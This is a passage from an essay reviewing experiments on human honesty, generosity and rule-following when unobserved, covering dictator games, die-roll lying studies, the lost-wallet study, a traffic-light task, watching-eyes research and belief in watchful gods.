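A second group could also take $1 from the recipient. Only 35% of this group gave anything, and the mean gift fell to 33 cents, although the chance to take a dollar should make no difference to someone who wants to give $2 because he cares about the recipient. In a third group, where dictators could take up to $5, 10% gave something and dictators took $2.48 on average. List notes that Bardsley had earlier found much the same in a game where dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to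 two. Zhang and Ortmann found that a taking option clearly reduces giving, correcting Engel, who had reported no significant effect.

List suggests that the usual game encourages students to give. A person in authority hands a student some money and asks whether he would like to share it, and he can refuse only by making the most selfish choice available. When he can also take money from the recipient, he can give nothing and still feel that he has behaved decently. Even then, some students left the recipient money they could have taken, which List regards as evidence that they cared about more than their own earnings.

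Bolton and colleagues also found that giving depended on the options available. When dictators could give only $5 or nothing, 93% gave nothing, compared with 56% when they could also give amounts in between. When they could give only $5 or $4, an equal split cost just a dollar more, but they were no more inclined to choose it. Bolton and colleagues infer that people decide what their own fair share is and make sure they get at least that much, rather than giving for the pleasure of being kind.

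In List's last group, dictators earned $10 and recipients earned $5 by sorting mail for a charity for 30 minutes. Dictators could again give or take up to $5. Only 6% gave anything, 28% took, and 66% did neither. Earning the money made people less inclined to take, but not more inclined to give. Giving can almost disappear when experimenters combine earned money with anonymity and high stakes. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) cites an experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren in which 97% of dictators kept everything under those conditions.

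These results complicate the studies of secrecy, because concealment might also change what people think they ought to do. *Why Does Anonymity Make Us Misbehave* (2020) separates that possibility from a change in how much people will give up to do what they think they ought to do. The difference matters for Glaucon's argument because a man who still thinks he should share, but stops because nobody can see him, was managing his reputation. If he instead comes to believe that the situation doesn't call for a gift, he may be following his own rules as faithfully as before.

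### People who did not know they were in an experiment

Even in the best double-blind experiments, people know that someone is studying what they do. Winking and Mizer (2013) played a version of the dictator game at a bus stop with people who did not know they were in an experiment, and found no altruistic giving.

Stoop (2013), in *From the lab to the field*, got a very different result using envelopes of money that appeared to have reached the wrong household. Recipients could keep the envelope or send it on to its owner. People who did not know about the experiment behaved about as well as people who did. Fessler (2009), in *Return of the lost letter*, similarly found that presenting a lost-letter situation as an experiment did not make people more altruistic.

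Winking describes the evidence from such field studies as mixed, and there are so few that it is hard to say how much people give when they don't know they are being studied. The studies also measure different behavior. A person at a bus stop who keeps unexpected money is declining to give away something that nobody else was owed. A misdelivered envelope already belongs to someone, so keeping it is closer to taking the other worker's wages, which most of List's mail sorters refused to do.

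## Do people tell the truth and keep rules when no one can check?

People who lie for money usually know they are breaking a rule, whereas a player who keeps all the money in a dictator game may not feel that he has broken one. When people are paid according to the chance outcomes they report, researchers can measure lying without identifying individual liars, because they know how often each outcome should occur.

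Suppose 100 people each toss a coin in private, and an experimenter pays everyone who reports heads. If 70 report heads, nobody can tell which of them are lying. But about 50 people should have seen tails and only 30 reported it, so about 20 of those 50 lied, or 40%. As a formula,

share who lied = 1 − (share reporting the low outcome ÷ chance of the low outcome),

which here is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. This assumes that nobody who saw heads reported tails. The answer is also only approximate. In 100 tosses the number of tails could easily be anywhere from 40 to 60, which would put the share of liars between 25% and 50%.

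In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) used a die instead of a coin. Students in Zurich rolled it at their desks and typed in the result of their first roll. They were paid the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to keep rolling to check that the die was fair, so no one could tell from the die what the first roll had been.

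About 39% of the students were fully honest, and about 20% lied as much as they could. In *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm*, Crede and von Bieberstein found that only 6.4% of the students reported a six, which paid nothing, although about 16.7% should have rolled one. The 39% figure comes from dividing 6.4 by 16.7, which gives the share of people who admit to rolling a six if nobody falsely claims one.

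Roughly another 20% lied by less than they could have, for example by claiming a four. They gave up a franc they could have taken without risk. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think these students were disguising their lies because they wanted to keep a picture of themselves as honest and not greedy.

### How much money people leave on the table

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies of this type, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. Because the games differed, the researchers put all the reports on a common scale, where 0 is the average payoff if everyone tells the truth and 1 is the payoff if everyone tells the most profitable lie. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

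In a coin game that pays $1 for heads, people in an honest group would earn 50 cents each on average, and people in a group that always reported heads would earn $1 each. A score of 0.234 means people earn about 62 cents on average. In the example above, 62 people would report heads instead of 70, and a little under a quarter of those who saw tails would have lied.

Larger prizes hardly changed this. The most that people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50 in an experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017). An extra dollar changed the average score by at most 0.005 in either direction. People also behaved much the same when the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found that students who took part a second time were less honest, but in the pooled studies people who reported repeatedly claimed less.

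Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who cheated in these games were also more likely to cheat outside the laboratory.

### Lies that someone could detect

A person who tells the truth about a private coin toss may still care how the report looks. Anyone who claims the top prize comes under some suspicion, and more so when that prize is rare. Abeler and colleagues used this to test whether reputation matters even when nobody can prove a lie. Students drew a chip from an envelope and reported whether it was worth £4 or £10. The share of £10 chips was 10% for one group and 60% for another.

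In each group, about 131 students should have drawn a £4 chip. In the first group 80 reported one, so about 39% of those who drew £4 lied. In the second only 43 did, so about 67% lied. The lie and the gain were the same in both groups, but the second group's lies were easier to believe, so a purely private dislike of lying can't explain the difference.

Kajackaite and Gneezy had taken a more direct approach, comparing lies that an experimenter could detect with lies that nobody could. Abeler and colleagues made a similar comparison with 288 students and also found that people lied considerably less when the experimenter could learn the truth. In one version, the students drew a numbered chip from a real envelope. In the other, a computer made the draw and stored it, and the students were to take that number of pound coins from an envelope on the desk and leave. This made people more honest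 even though they had chosen their own seats, so the experimenter could discover that someone at a certain desk had lied but not who it was.

To explain these results, Abeler and colleagues combine two costs of lying. In a simple version of their model, a player who makes a report worth r receives

r − c − θ × Λ(r).

Here c is how much a report troubles the player's conscience, which is zero for a truthful report. Λ(r) is the share of liars among players who report r, and θ is how much the player minds looking like one of them. In the paper's example, a die pays 1 to 6, c is 3 for a lie, and θ is spread evenly from 0 to 12 across players. In that case, about 37% of those who claim a six are lying.

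A player who rolls a two would gain 4 by claiming a six but lose 3 to her conscience, leaving a net gain of 1. She lies only if 0.37 × θ is less than 1, which means her θ must be below about 2.7. Fewer than one player in four has a θ that low. If nobody could draw any conclusion from her report, she would lie whatever her θ. A player who rolls a three would gain only 3 by claiming a six, so conscience alone keeps him honest. These numbers reproduce the pooled die rolls quite well, but Abeler and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not as the best estimate. A fixed penalty for lying is also hard to reconcile with the finding that bigger prizes hardly matter.

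Some studies find that an audience makes less difference or affects only some people. *On social norms and observability in dishonest behavior* (2023) reports a die-rolling experiment in which a nudge toward honesty worked but letting other participants judge decisions had no effect. In *Observability, Honesty, and the Social Image Costs of Lying*, Bosch-Rosa, Nosenzo and Neyse (2025) tested the same people with and without observability in a German household survey. Men and former citizens of East Germany showed a stronger aversion to lying when others could detect it.

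### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Participants in all these games know that someone is studying them. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues avoided this by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant went to the counter of a bank, hotel, post office, museum, police station or similar institution, told an employee that he had found the wallet around the corner, and asked them to take care of it. He said he was in a hurry and left without giving his name.

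The wallets were transparent card cases, so employees could see the contents. Each held a key, a grocery list in the local language and three business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held money, worth $13.45 after adjusting for local prices. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Across these three countries, the reporting rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger. When the researchers asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results, they guessed on average that the rate would fall from 73% with no money to 55% with the larger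 sum. A group of 279 leading economists predicted almost no change.

Concern for the owner explains part of the behaviour. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also held a key, which is useful only to the owner. Cohn and colleagues think the effect of money itself comes mostly from people not wanting to see themselves as thieves. In surveys, people said failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key made no clear difference.

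The effect of money was about the same whether or not other people were present or the building had security cameras, and across American states with different laws on lost property. This suggests that fear of discovery does not explain why money helped. Employees were not keeping the cash either, since more than 98% of the money was still inside the wallets that the researchers collected.

These checks concern the difference money makes. They don't show how many employees would have written to the owner if they had been certain nobody would know. Even with no camera or colleague nearby, the assistant who handed over the wallet had seen the employee and knew where to find him. Employees may also feel that lost property is part of their job. Scientific American notes that the study does not show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost wallet found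 honesty*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, adds that the assistant had apparently just chosen not to keep the money, and that his example may have encouraged the employee to be honest too.

The reporting rates are also an imperfect measure of dishonesty, because an employee who never emails may have stolen the wallet or may have put it in a drawer and forgotten it. The rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and national wealth explained little of the variation.

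### Waiting at a red light for no reason

Keeping a stranger's wallet harms the stranger, so concern for others can make people honest even if they have no respect for rules. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tried to remove this motive and every other ordinary reason to obey, in experiments with 14,034 people, nearly all recruited online.

In the main task, each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with $1, which shrank by five cents every second, and the light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants read in the instructions that the rule was to wait for green, but also that they could cross at any time and would earn the most by crossing as fast as possible. Waiting cost them 50% to 60% of the money, helped nobody and earned no reward, and there was no penalty for crossing on red.

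Even so, 70% of participants waited. When the researchers first asked two questions to make sure people understood what waiting would cost, 58% waited. In a version that replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, which had nothing to do with roads, 60% waited.

Gächter and colleagues propose four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, incentives such as punishment or reputation, social expectations, and social preferences (concern for how the outcome affects others). Social expectations include beliefs about what other people do and what they approve of. In the basic task, participants earn more by disobeying and their choice affects nobody else, so the possible reasons to wait are respect for the rule and social expectations.

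People did have such expectations, even about a rule for a circle on a screen. In a separate group of observers, 90% thought most people would consider breaking the rule socially inappropriate, and the typical guess was that 60% of participants would obey. To separate respect for the rule from these expectations, the researchers asked further participants what they would do in five scenarios, ranging from one where hardly anyone disapproved of breaking the rule to one where almost everyone did. Obedience rose from 35% with the least disapproval to 56% with the most. When the scenarios varied how many others obeyed, it rose from about 29% to 56%.

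In these experiments and a later repetition combined, about 23% of people followed the rule in every scenario. Gächter and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on how many people intrinsically respect the rule. Around 30% followed it only when enough others did or when enough others disapproved of breaking it. Of the three explanations of good conduct, an internalised norm best fits the people who always followed the rule. They may have internalised a general habit of following rules, though they can't have internalised a rule about this particular circle. The conditional group is harder to classify, because they may be imagining other people's disapproval or taking other people's behaviour as a sign of whether the rule deserves respect.

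In the last set of experiments, the researchers added the missing motives one at a time:

| Version of the task | Motive added | Share who waited |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | None | 55% |
| Jumping the light cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | Concern for others | 61% |
| It also brings a 10% chance of losing all the money | Weak incentive | 62% |
| The chance of losing the money is 90% | Strong incentive | 78% |

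The strong penalty made it more profitable to obey the rule than to break it, but it raised compliance by only 16 percentage points, from a rate already above 60%. More than a fifth of participants still jumped the light. Some may have gambled on escaping the penalty, and about 6% of people broke the rule in every scenario.

### When other people break the rule

More than 7,000 of the participants then repeated the task while watching one to six other circles, which replayed the movements of earlier players. The earlier players couldn't see the participants, so any effect came from watching others and not from being watched. Among people who repeated the task alone, 77% waited. Seeing only players who obeyed the rule raised this share slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered it by about eight percentage points. When all six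 broke the rule, 55% still waited.

The proportion of rule-breakers mattered more than their number. People who had seen more rule-breaking were still more likely to jump the light themselves in a third round, which everyone played alone. Moving from no rule-breakers to all rule-breakers in the second round corresponded to about 12 percentage points more rule-breaking in the third. Seeing others jump the light also made doing so seem less inappropriate to people, but did not change their opinion of waiting.

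Beliefs about others seem to matter less for lying. Abeler and colleagues led one group of students to believe that 41% of earlier participants had claimed the £10 chip, and another that 62% had. In the first group 55% then claimed it themselves, compared with 49% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But this result may be compatible with the one from the traffic-light task. There, behaviour changed by 20 to 25 points when obedience by others went from almost none to almost complete, so a 21-point shift in beliefs should change it by only about five points. The lying experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 15 points.

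### Do participants suspect that someone is watching?

A sceptic may reply that participants never fully believe they are alone. An experimenter gave them the die, and they may suspect a hidden camera. Even a slight suspicion might keep them honest, because the sums are so small.

Crede and von Bieberstein found that students at a German university seemed to lie less about die rolls when told that a computer would save them. Of the 56 students who rolled a real die in private, 61% claimed one of the two best payoffs, which chance should have given to 33%, so at least a quarter or so had probably lied. Another 84 students rolled a digital die after reading that the computer would save the result, although the experimenter would not check it before paying them. Of these, 93% reported their roll truthfully, and half of the six who didn't reported a lower number than they had rolled. Saving the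 rolls should have made little difference if the students with the real die already felt watched, so many of them must have believed that nobody could check.

This only partly answers the sceptic. It shows that the students who lied felt safe, but the others may have been honest because they suspected that someone could check. If so, many of them should lie when given stronger guarantees of secrecy.

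Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave students an envelope of five coins. The students rolled the die, took what they claimed to have won, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it into a box by the door, so the experimenter could not learn which student had claimed what. Lying increased only slightly compared with when the experimenter knew each student's claim. In *Observability and lying*, Fries, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) found that making reports more anonymous did not change the average report, but letting the experimenter see the draw reduced cheating.

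In a "mind game", a player silently makes a prediction, sees a random draw and then reports whether the prediction was right, so no one can check the report, even with a hidden camera. Jiang (2013), in *Cheating in Mind Games*, compared two versions that differed only in the order of the steps, and found that the order significantly changed how much people cheated. If everyone cheated whenever it was safe, the order would make no difference, so some people hold back even when no one can check. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (2024) compared a mind game with an online game in which the researcher could see the draw, and found that observability had a particularly strong effect, which suggests that other people hold back only when someone can check.

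The traffic-light task is more exposed to the sceptic's objection than the die or the mind game. The researchers could not identify their online participants, but they could see which accounts had jumped the light. Participants might also have feared that the researchers would refuse to approve their work, which could cost them more than the few cents they gained by jumping the light. Gächter and colleagues repeated the task with 103 students in a university laboratory, where this fear did not arise, and 60% waited. But the experimenter knew who the students were, so neither setting removes both worries.

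Participants may also have waited because an experimenter told them to. Gächter and colleagues accept this but argue that it is no flaw, since every rule demands something and they wanted to know whether people comply. But obeying a researcher for 12 seconds is a weaker test than keeping a rule for years after the person who made it has gone. The employees who received the lost wallets had no experimenter to please or suspect, though many had a manager they may have wanted to please.

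## Do pictures of eyes and belief in watching gods improve behaviour?

People can feel watched even when they know that nobody is watching. According to the evolutionary legacy hypothesis, human brains evolved in small groups whose members met repeatedly, so people may automatically protect their reputations at any sign of an onlooker, even a photograph. The watching-eyes effect is the claim that pictures of eyes make people behave better. If the effect is strong, some of the money that people give in completely anonymous dictator games may come from this automatic concern for reputation instead of an internalised norm.

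### Eyespots and an honesty box

Haley and Fessler (2005), in *Nobody's watching?*, put stylised eyes on the computer screens of people playing an anonymous dictator game. The experiment had 124 participants. Average gifts were 31% higher with a faint version of the eyes and 55% higher with a clearer one, according to Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*

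*Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, 2006) tested the idea in a coffee room at Newcastle University. The 48 members of the psychology division paid for drinks through an honesty box, and colleagues were unlikely to notice if someone didn't pay. For ten weeks, the researchers alternated the banner above the price list between a pair of eyes and flowers. Each week they counted the money and divided it by the milk consumed, to allow for busy and quiet weeks. People paid 2.76 times as much in weeks with eyes (41.7p per litre of milk) as in weeks with flowers (15.1p).

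Even the higher figure is low. Tea cost 30p, and a litre of milk is enough for perhaps 30 cups. Unless most of the milk was used for something else, people did not pay for the great majority of their drinks, including when the pictures showed eyes.

Bateson and colleagues argued that if photocopied eyes could have this effect, the generosity people show in anonymous experiments might also come from stray cues of being watched, and concern for reputation might be enough to explain it.

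*Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited* (Carbon and Hesslinger, 2011) found several weaknesses in the experiment. The pictures of eyes and flowers alternated weekly, so any fortnightly pattern in who came to work would look like an effect of the eyes. The researchers also had only weekly totals, which a few conscientious people could have changed. Correcting the analysis for unequal variation raised the p-value from 0.011 to 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A simpler test that only ranks the weeks still gave 0.016. The week with eyes brought in more money in 24 of the 25 possible pairings of a week with eyes and a week with flowers.

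Carbon and Hesslinger also ran their own experiment, in which 138 students answered a page of questions about how they would behave. The page showed either eyes or flowers. The eyes made no difference to the answers, but nobody had to pay for anything, so the experiment did not repeat the coffee-room study.

### More givers or larger gifts?

In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game*, Nettle, Harper and colleagues (2013) tested whether pictures of eyes raise the average gift or persuade more people to give something. In a curtained cubicle with posters of either eyes or the university's logo, 118 students each divided £5. With eyes, 80% gave something, compared with 63% without. But those who gave averaged £1.98 with eyes and £2.44 without. The two differences cancelled out, since 80% of £1.98 and 63% of £2.44 are both about £1.55.

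Nettle and colleagues then pooled seven dictator-game studies with 887 participants and found the same pattern. Eyes had almost no effect on the average gift (d = 0.04), but 79.4% of people gave something with eyes and 73.4% without. The odds of giving (the number of givers per non-giver) were about 1.4 times as high with eyes. The evidence for this increase was not strong, since the true ratio could plausibly have been as low as 1.02, where 1 means no difference. Nettle and colleagues suggest that people who see eyes avoid extremes so as not to look mean or foolishly generous.

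### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Larger reviews followed, and they seem to contradict one another:

| Review | Behaviour covered | Evidence | Result with eye images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettle and colleagues | Dictator games | 7 studies, 887 people | No change in the average gift; slightly more people gave |
| Northover and colleagues | Dictator games and gifts to charity | 26 experiments on amounts (2,732 people), 27 on the share who gave (19,512 people) | No significant effect on either |
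| Dear and colleagues | Littering, lying, theft and other antisocial acts | 15 experiments, 2,035 people | Odds of misbehaving 35% lower |
| Wang and colleagues | All kinds of behaviour | 91 articles, 216 effects | Small improvement (g = 0.117; log odds ratio 0.231) |

The second review, which Stefanie Northover describes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, contradicts the earlier finding that eyes increase the number of givers. She also notes that many studies find an effect only under some condition, which differs between studies. In one study eyes affected men but not women, in another they affected only people who were not angry, and in others they worked only when few people were around, or only when many were. Such patterns can easily arise by chance. A researcher who tests five groups in which eyes do nothing has about a 23% chance of finding at least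 one significant effect. In a separate paper on moral judgement, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) ran two small meta-analyses of six experiments each. One found no significant effect and the other found a borderline one.

Dear and colleagues object that Northover's review of generosity included two experiments conducted in the dark, where nobody would expect pictures of eyes to have an effect, and one designed to show that the pictures do not increase generosity towards outsiders. Their main explanation for the disagreement, though, is that generosity and misconduct affect reputations differently. Littering or lying almost always looks bad, but giving a great deal doesn't look much better than giving a fair amount. People who feel watched should therefore misbehave less, without necessarily giving more.

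This explanation is plausible, but the 35% reduction is in the odds of misbehaving, so the number of people misbehaving falls by less than 35%. If 40 people in 100 drop litter when no picture of eyes is displayed, the odds are 40 to 60. Reducing those odds by 35% leaves about 30 people dropping litter, a fall of a quarter. The margin of error is also wide, from a 10% to a 53% reduction in odds.

Some of the studies tested pictures of eyes together with other cues. In one, signs beside bicycle racks also carried a police logo and the words "Cycle Thieves We're Watching You". Thefts fell from 39 to 15 at racks with signs but rose from 31 to 51 at racks without them, so the total hardly changed. The thieves may have believed the words and moved to the racks without signs.

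Dear and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but one of their checks seems to have gone wrong. The check estimates what a very large study would find, based on how results change with the studies' precision. Correcting for bias normally shrinks an effect, but theirs grew from a log odds ratio of −0.42 to −3.14, which would mean that pictures of eyes reduce the odds of misbehaviour by 96%. They appear to have entered z-scores, which measure how far a result stands out from chance, instead of effect sizes. The same check run on the effect sizes in their table gives a reduction in odds of about 27%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

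The widest review, *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), found a log odds ratio of 0.231. This means that if 50 people in 100 would do the right thing without eye cues, about 56 would with them. For the degree of good behaviour, the review found a g of 0.117, which can be read like a d. In the earlier dictator game example, an effect of that size would add about 23 cents to a $3 gift, less than half of the 57 cents that real observation would add.

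Wang and colleagues also tested the usual explanations for the disagreement. The size of the effect did not differ significantly by type of behaviour, type of experiment, or whether the study was published. This is some evidence against the idea that pictures of eyes mainly affect misconduct, although comparisons between small and varied groups of studies can easily miss a real difference.

### Preregistered tests and recent studies

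*No effect of 'watching eyes'* (Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered dictator game with 355 Canadian students. The researchers published their predictions and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Some students saw eyes on the screen just before deciding how to divide $10, and others saw a blank background. A third group wore numbered lanyards and knew that everyone's decisions would appear on a whiteboard beside those numbers.

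The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they gave, even though the whiteboard made students feel watched. Asked on a seven-point scale whether someone was watching how much they gave, students in the whiteboard group averaged 3.64, compared with 2.74 for those who had seen a blank screen. The eyes did not make students feel watched, and those who had seen them averaged 2.39.

Because real publicity had no clear effect in this experiment, the result can't show that pictures are weaker than real observers. Students gave $4.06 on average, and more than half of them gave $5, so there was little room for improvement. If the true effect is as small as Wang and colleagues estimate, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in seven.

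Otsubo, Masuda and Yamaguchi (2023), in *"Watching Eyes" Do Not Strengthen the Behavioral Intention of Donating Blood*, used a much larger sample of 1,408 Japanese adults. Participants read an essay about either the importance of giving blood or a neutral topic. Then, while looking at eyes or a control image, they said whether they intended to donate. Eyes made no significant difference after either essay. But the experiment measured intentions, and saying that one might give blood takes no effort. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* found no effect on online gifts of money either.

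The newest studies also give little support to the effect. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game*, ran two online experiments with 260 and 256 people. In this game one player proposes how to divide the money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers offered almost exactly the same amount whether they saw an eye or a cloud. In the second experiment, 75% of those who saw the eye proposed an equal split, compared with 89% of those who saw the cloud, the opposite of the prediction. But the game may be a weak test of the effect, because average offers were above half in every group and a proposer who fears a refusal has a selfish reason to be fair.

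*Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants imagined eyes instead of looking at a picture of them. They were willing to give more to a charity than people who imagined flowers or nothing, but no more to an anonymous stranger. Imagining eyes also made them feel more observed, but this feeling did not explain their greater willingness to give. The researchers suggest that the eyes reminded people of their own norms.

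In *Watching Eyes at Home*, Windmann (2026) asked households in Frankfurt to stick pictures of eyes on their own waste bins, to discourage them from throwing food scraps in with general rubbish. As winter approached, the weight of separately collected organic waste fell by 19.7% and 18.8% in two areas that received eyes, by 27.2% in an area that received a different sticker, and by 22.0% in a district that received nothing. Windmann had only one total per area, so could not test whether the differences were due to chance. The totals also included autumn leaves, and the collection schedule in the area with the other sticker was offset by a week. Three residents sent the eyes back in protest, one with a note calling informers the greatest scoundrels in the country.

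### Does the laboratory give eyes a fair test?

Nettle, in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), objects to books that say the coffee-room result failed to replicate. He claims only that pictures of eyes can improve behaviour when people are doing something real, don't know they are in an experiment, have few real people around them and seldom behave well to begin with. Participants in a laboratory know that a researcher is studying them, and most already give something, so a picture can add little. Nettle says he knows of no attempt to repeat the coffee-room study itself, and he cites successful studies of other behaviour under similar conditions, including one of charitable giving in a Japanese tavern.

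He is right that a result from one setting may not carry over to another. The students in Rotella's experiment fit his description of the laboratory well, since they gave generously and felt slightly watched even without pictures of eyes. In another study that supports him, pictures of eyes on charity buckets in supermarkets raised donations by 48%.

The field evidence is less favourable than Nettle suggests. Rotella and colleagues list a study of newspaper honesty boxes, a setting much like the coffee room, among the failed replications. Nettle counts Keep Britain Tidy's campaign against dog fouling as a success, while Dear and colleagues code it as showing no reduction. Fouling fell by roughly half near the posters, but by almost as much in the comparison areas. Field studies also conflict on whether eyes work better in quiet places or busy ones, which casts doubt on Nettle's condition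 that few real people should be around.

Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, came close to meeting his conditions. They studied 114 medical students in the United Arab Emirates who thought they were only practising how to take blood pressure. A picture of eyes, a security camera or a tree was above the basin where the students washed their hands. Washing benefits the patient but takes time from the student's practice. Students washed for slightly more than 20 seconds on average, about half the recommended minimum, and neither the eyes nor the camera made a significant difference to how long or how well they washed.

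Two people playing patients were in the room, however, and one of them was secretly recording how the students washed. Nettle could reply that the presence of real people had already produced any effect that pictures of eyes can have. The comparison between eyes and the tree also involved only 71 students, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

Koornneef and colleagues offer another explanation for the successful field studies. People who use the same coffee room every day may notice the pictures changing and suspect that someone is checking, or take the eyes as a sign that colleagues care about payment. The eyes would then work by changing what people believe about real observers. The best test would be to repeat the coffee-room experiment in many workplaces, showing the pictures in random order and recording individual payments. Until someone does, a small effect in some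 everyday settings remains possible, but the near tripling of payments looks like an unusually lucky result.

### Invisible people and moralising gods

People who see a picture of eyes know that the eyes aren't really watching them, whereas people who believe in a watchful spirit sincerely think someone is there, even though they see nothing. Dear and colleagues mention a theory connecting the two, in which belief in all-seeing, punishing gods may have spread as groups grew too large for members to watch one another, because it made people feel watched when alone.

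Piazza, Bering and Ingram (2011), in *"Princess Alice is watching you"*, tested the effect of belief in an invisible watcher on children aged five to six and eight to nine. The children played a throwing game with rules that made it very hard to win honestly. The experimenter left some of them alone and some with an adult. The rest heard that an invisible woman called Princess Alice was sitting in a chair in the room. A hidden camera recorded who cheated.

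Children who said they believed in the invisible Princess Alice resisted cheating about as well as those with a real adult in the room. The sceptical children who cheated first checked that she wasn't there, for example by feeling the chair. Leaving out the sceptics weakens the comparison, because children who believe what an adult tells them may also be more obedient. The researchers accounted for differences in temperament but could not assign belief at random.

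In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues (2016) studied belief in gods among 591 adults from eight communities, from hunter-gatherers in Tanzania to herders in Siberia. Each person had 30 coins and two cups. One cup might be for the player and the other for a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, players silently chose a cup, then rolled a die with two colours. One colour meant putting the coin in that cup, and the other meant using the opposite cup. Honest players would put 15 coins in each cup on average. Because the choice was silent, nobody could catch a cheat, as in the mind games described earlier.

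People who thought their god knew more about human conduct and punished people more for it put more coins in the distant stranger's cup. *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang et al., 2019) extended the research to 2,228 people and added a dictator game. Again, those who saw their gods as watchful and punishing favoured their own community less and shared more with distant people of the same religion. Whether they also shared more with people of other religions varied from place to place.

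These findings are correlations. Strict religious communities may teach both fear of a watchful god and fairness towards fellow believers, so believers might stay fair even without the fear. Belief in a punishing god also involves fear of punishment more than a wish for approval, so the results are weak evidence about approval seeking.

Shariff and Norenzayan (2007), in *God is watching you*, tested whether thoughts of God cause generosity by having people unscramble sentences containing words such as "divine" and "sacred" before an anonymous dictator game. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, those who had read the religious words gave an average of $4.22 out of $10, compared with $1.84 for the others. In a second experiment, words such as "jury" and "police" had about the same effect as the religious ones. This fits the idea that people give more when reminded of a watchful authority,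 but the words might equally have made them think about fairness.

Gomes and McCullough (2015), in *The effects of implicit religious primes on dictator game allocations*, repeated the central part of the second experiment with 650 people and a preregistered plan. They detected no effect of the religious words on gifts. A later meta-analysis of 93 religious priming studies by Shariff and colleagues found an effect among believers but no reliable effect among non-religious people, as we would expect if the words work by reminding people of a god they believe in. But when van Elk and colleagues re-analysed the data on prosocial behaviour using two methods of correcting for publication bias, they found an effect with only one of them.

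Like pictures of eyes, brief religious cues once seemed to have a powerful effect, but the finding has held up poorly. The failed replication counts against the claim that reading a few religious words reliably makes people generous. A settled belief that God sees everything could still influence behaviour, since people may already hold that belief when they enter the laboratory, whichever words they unscramble there.

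### If pictures fail, do real observers matter?

People who deliberately manage their reputations have no reason to respond to a poster, so the weak results for eye images are compatible with a strong wish for approval. These results also have little bearing on the evidence about real observers. The Michigan letters, for instance, worked by suggesting that neighbours would learn who had voted.

The weak results undermine Bateson and colleagues' suggestion, based on their coffee room study, that people give in anonymous experiments because stray cues make them feel watched. If eyes placed directly in front of a player barely change the average gift, fainter cues are unlikely to explain why anonymous players give at all.

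The results also don't rule out that an imagined audience can improve behaviour. The eyes on a poster belong to nobody in particular, whereas the walker on the empty beach pictures her sister, whose good opinion she values. A fairer test would use the face of someone the participant admires.

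## Do people do good to look good to others or to themselves?

People who care about their self-image, meaning what they believe about their own character, have a reason to behave well even when they are certain that nobody will find out, because they will still know what they did. A wish to look good to others gives them a reason only when someone else might find out. A good deed done in public serves both motives, which makes them hard to tell apart.

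### Kindness, money and image in one formula

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, describe a person who decides how much to contribute to a good cause. The person's payoff is

(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + x × [γ_a × E(v_a | a, y) − γ_y × E(v_y | a, y)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The contribution, such as hours of volunteering |
| v_a | How much the person values contributing, apart from any payment or admiration |
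| y | The payment for each unit contributed |
| v_y | How much the person values money |
| C(a) | The cost in time and effort |
| x | Visibility: how likely others are to learn of the act, how many of them, and for how long there is a record of it |
| E(v_a \| a, y) | How public-spirited observers think the person is, given the contribution and the payment |
| E(v_y \| a, y) | How greedy they think the person is |
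| γ_a, γ_y | How much the person wants to look public-spirited, and not to look greedy |

Observers know what the person did and what the person was paid for it, but they have to guess how much of the contribution came from kindness, how much from money and how much from a wish for admiration.

### Why payment can reduce good deeds

Payment makes it harder for observers to guess how kind a donor is. Imagine a town of 100 people, where anyone who gives blood loses 5 in time and discomfort. Forty people are kind and value helping patients at 4, but don't care about money. Another 20 care about money but not about helping patients, and the remaining 40 care about neither. Everyone likes to look kind, so donors gain 0.3 for each point by which observers think them kinder than non-donors.

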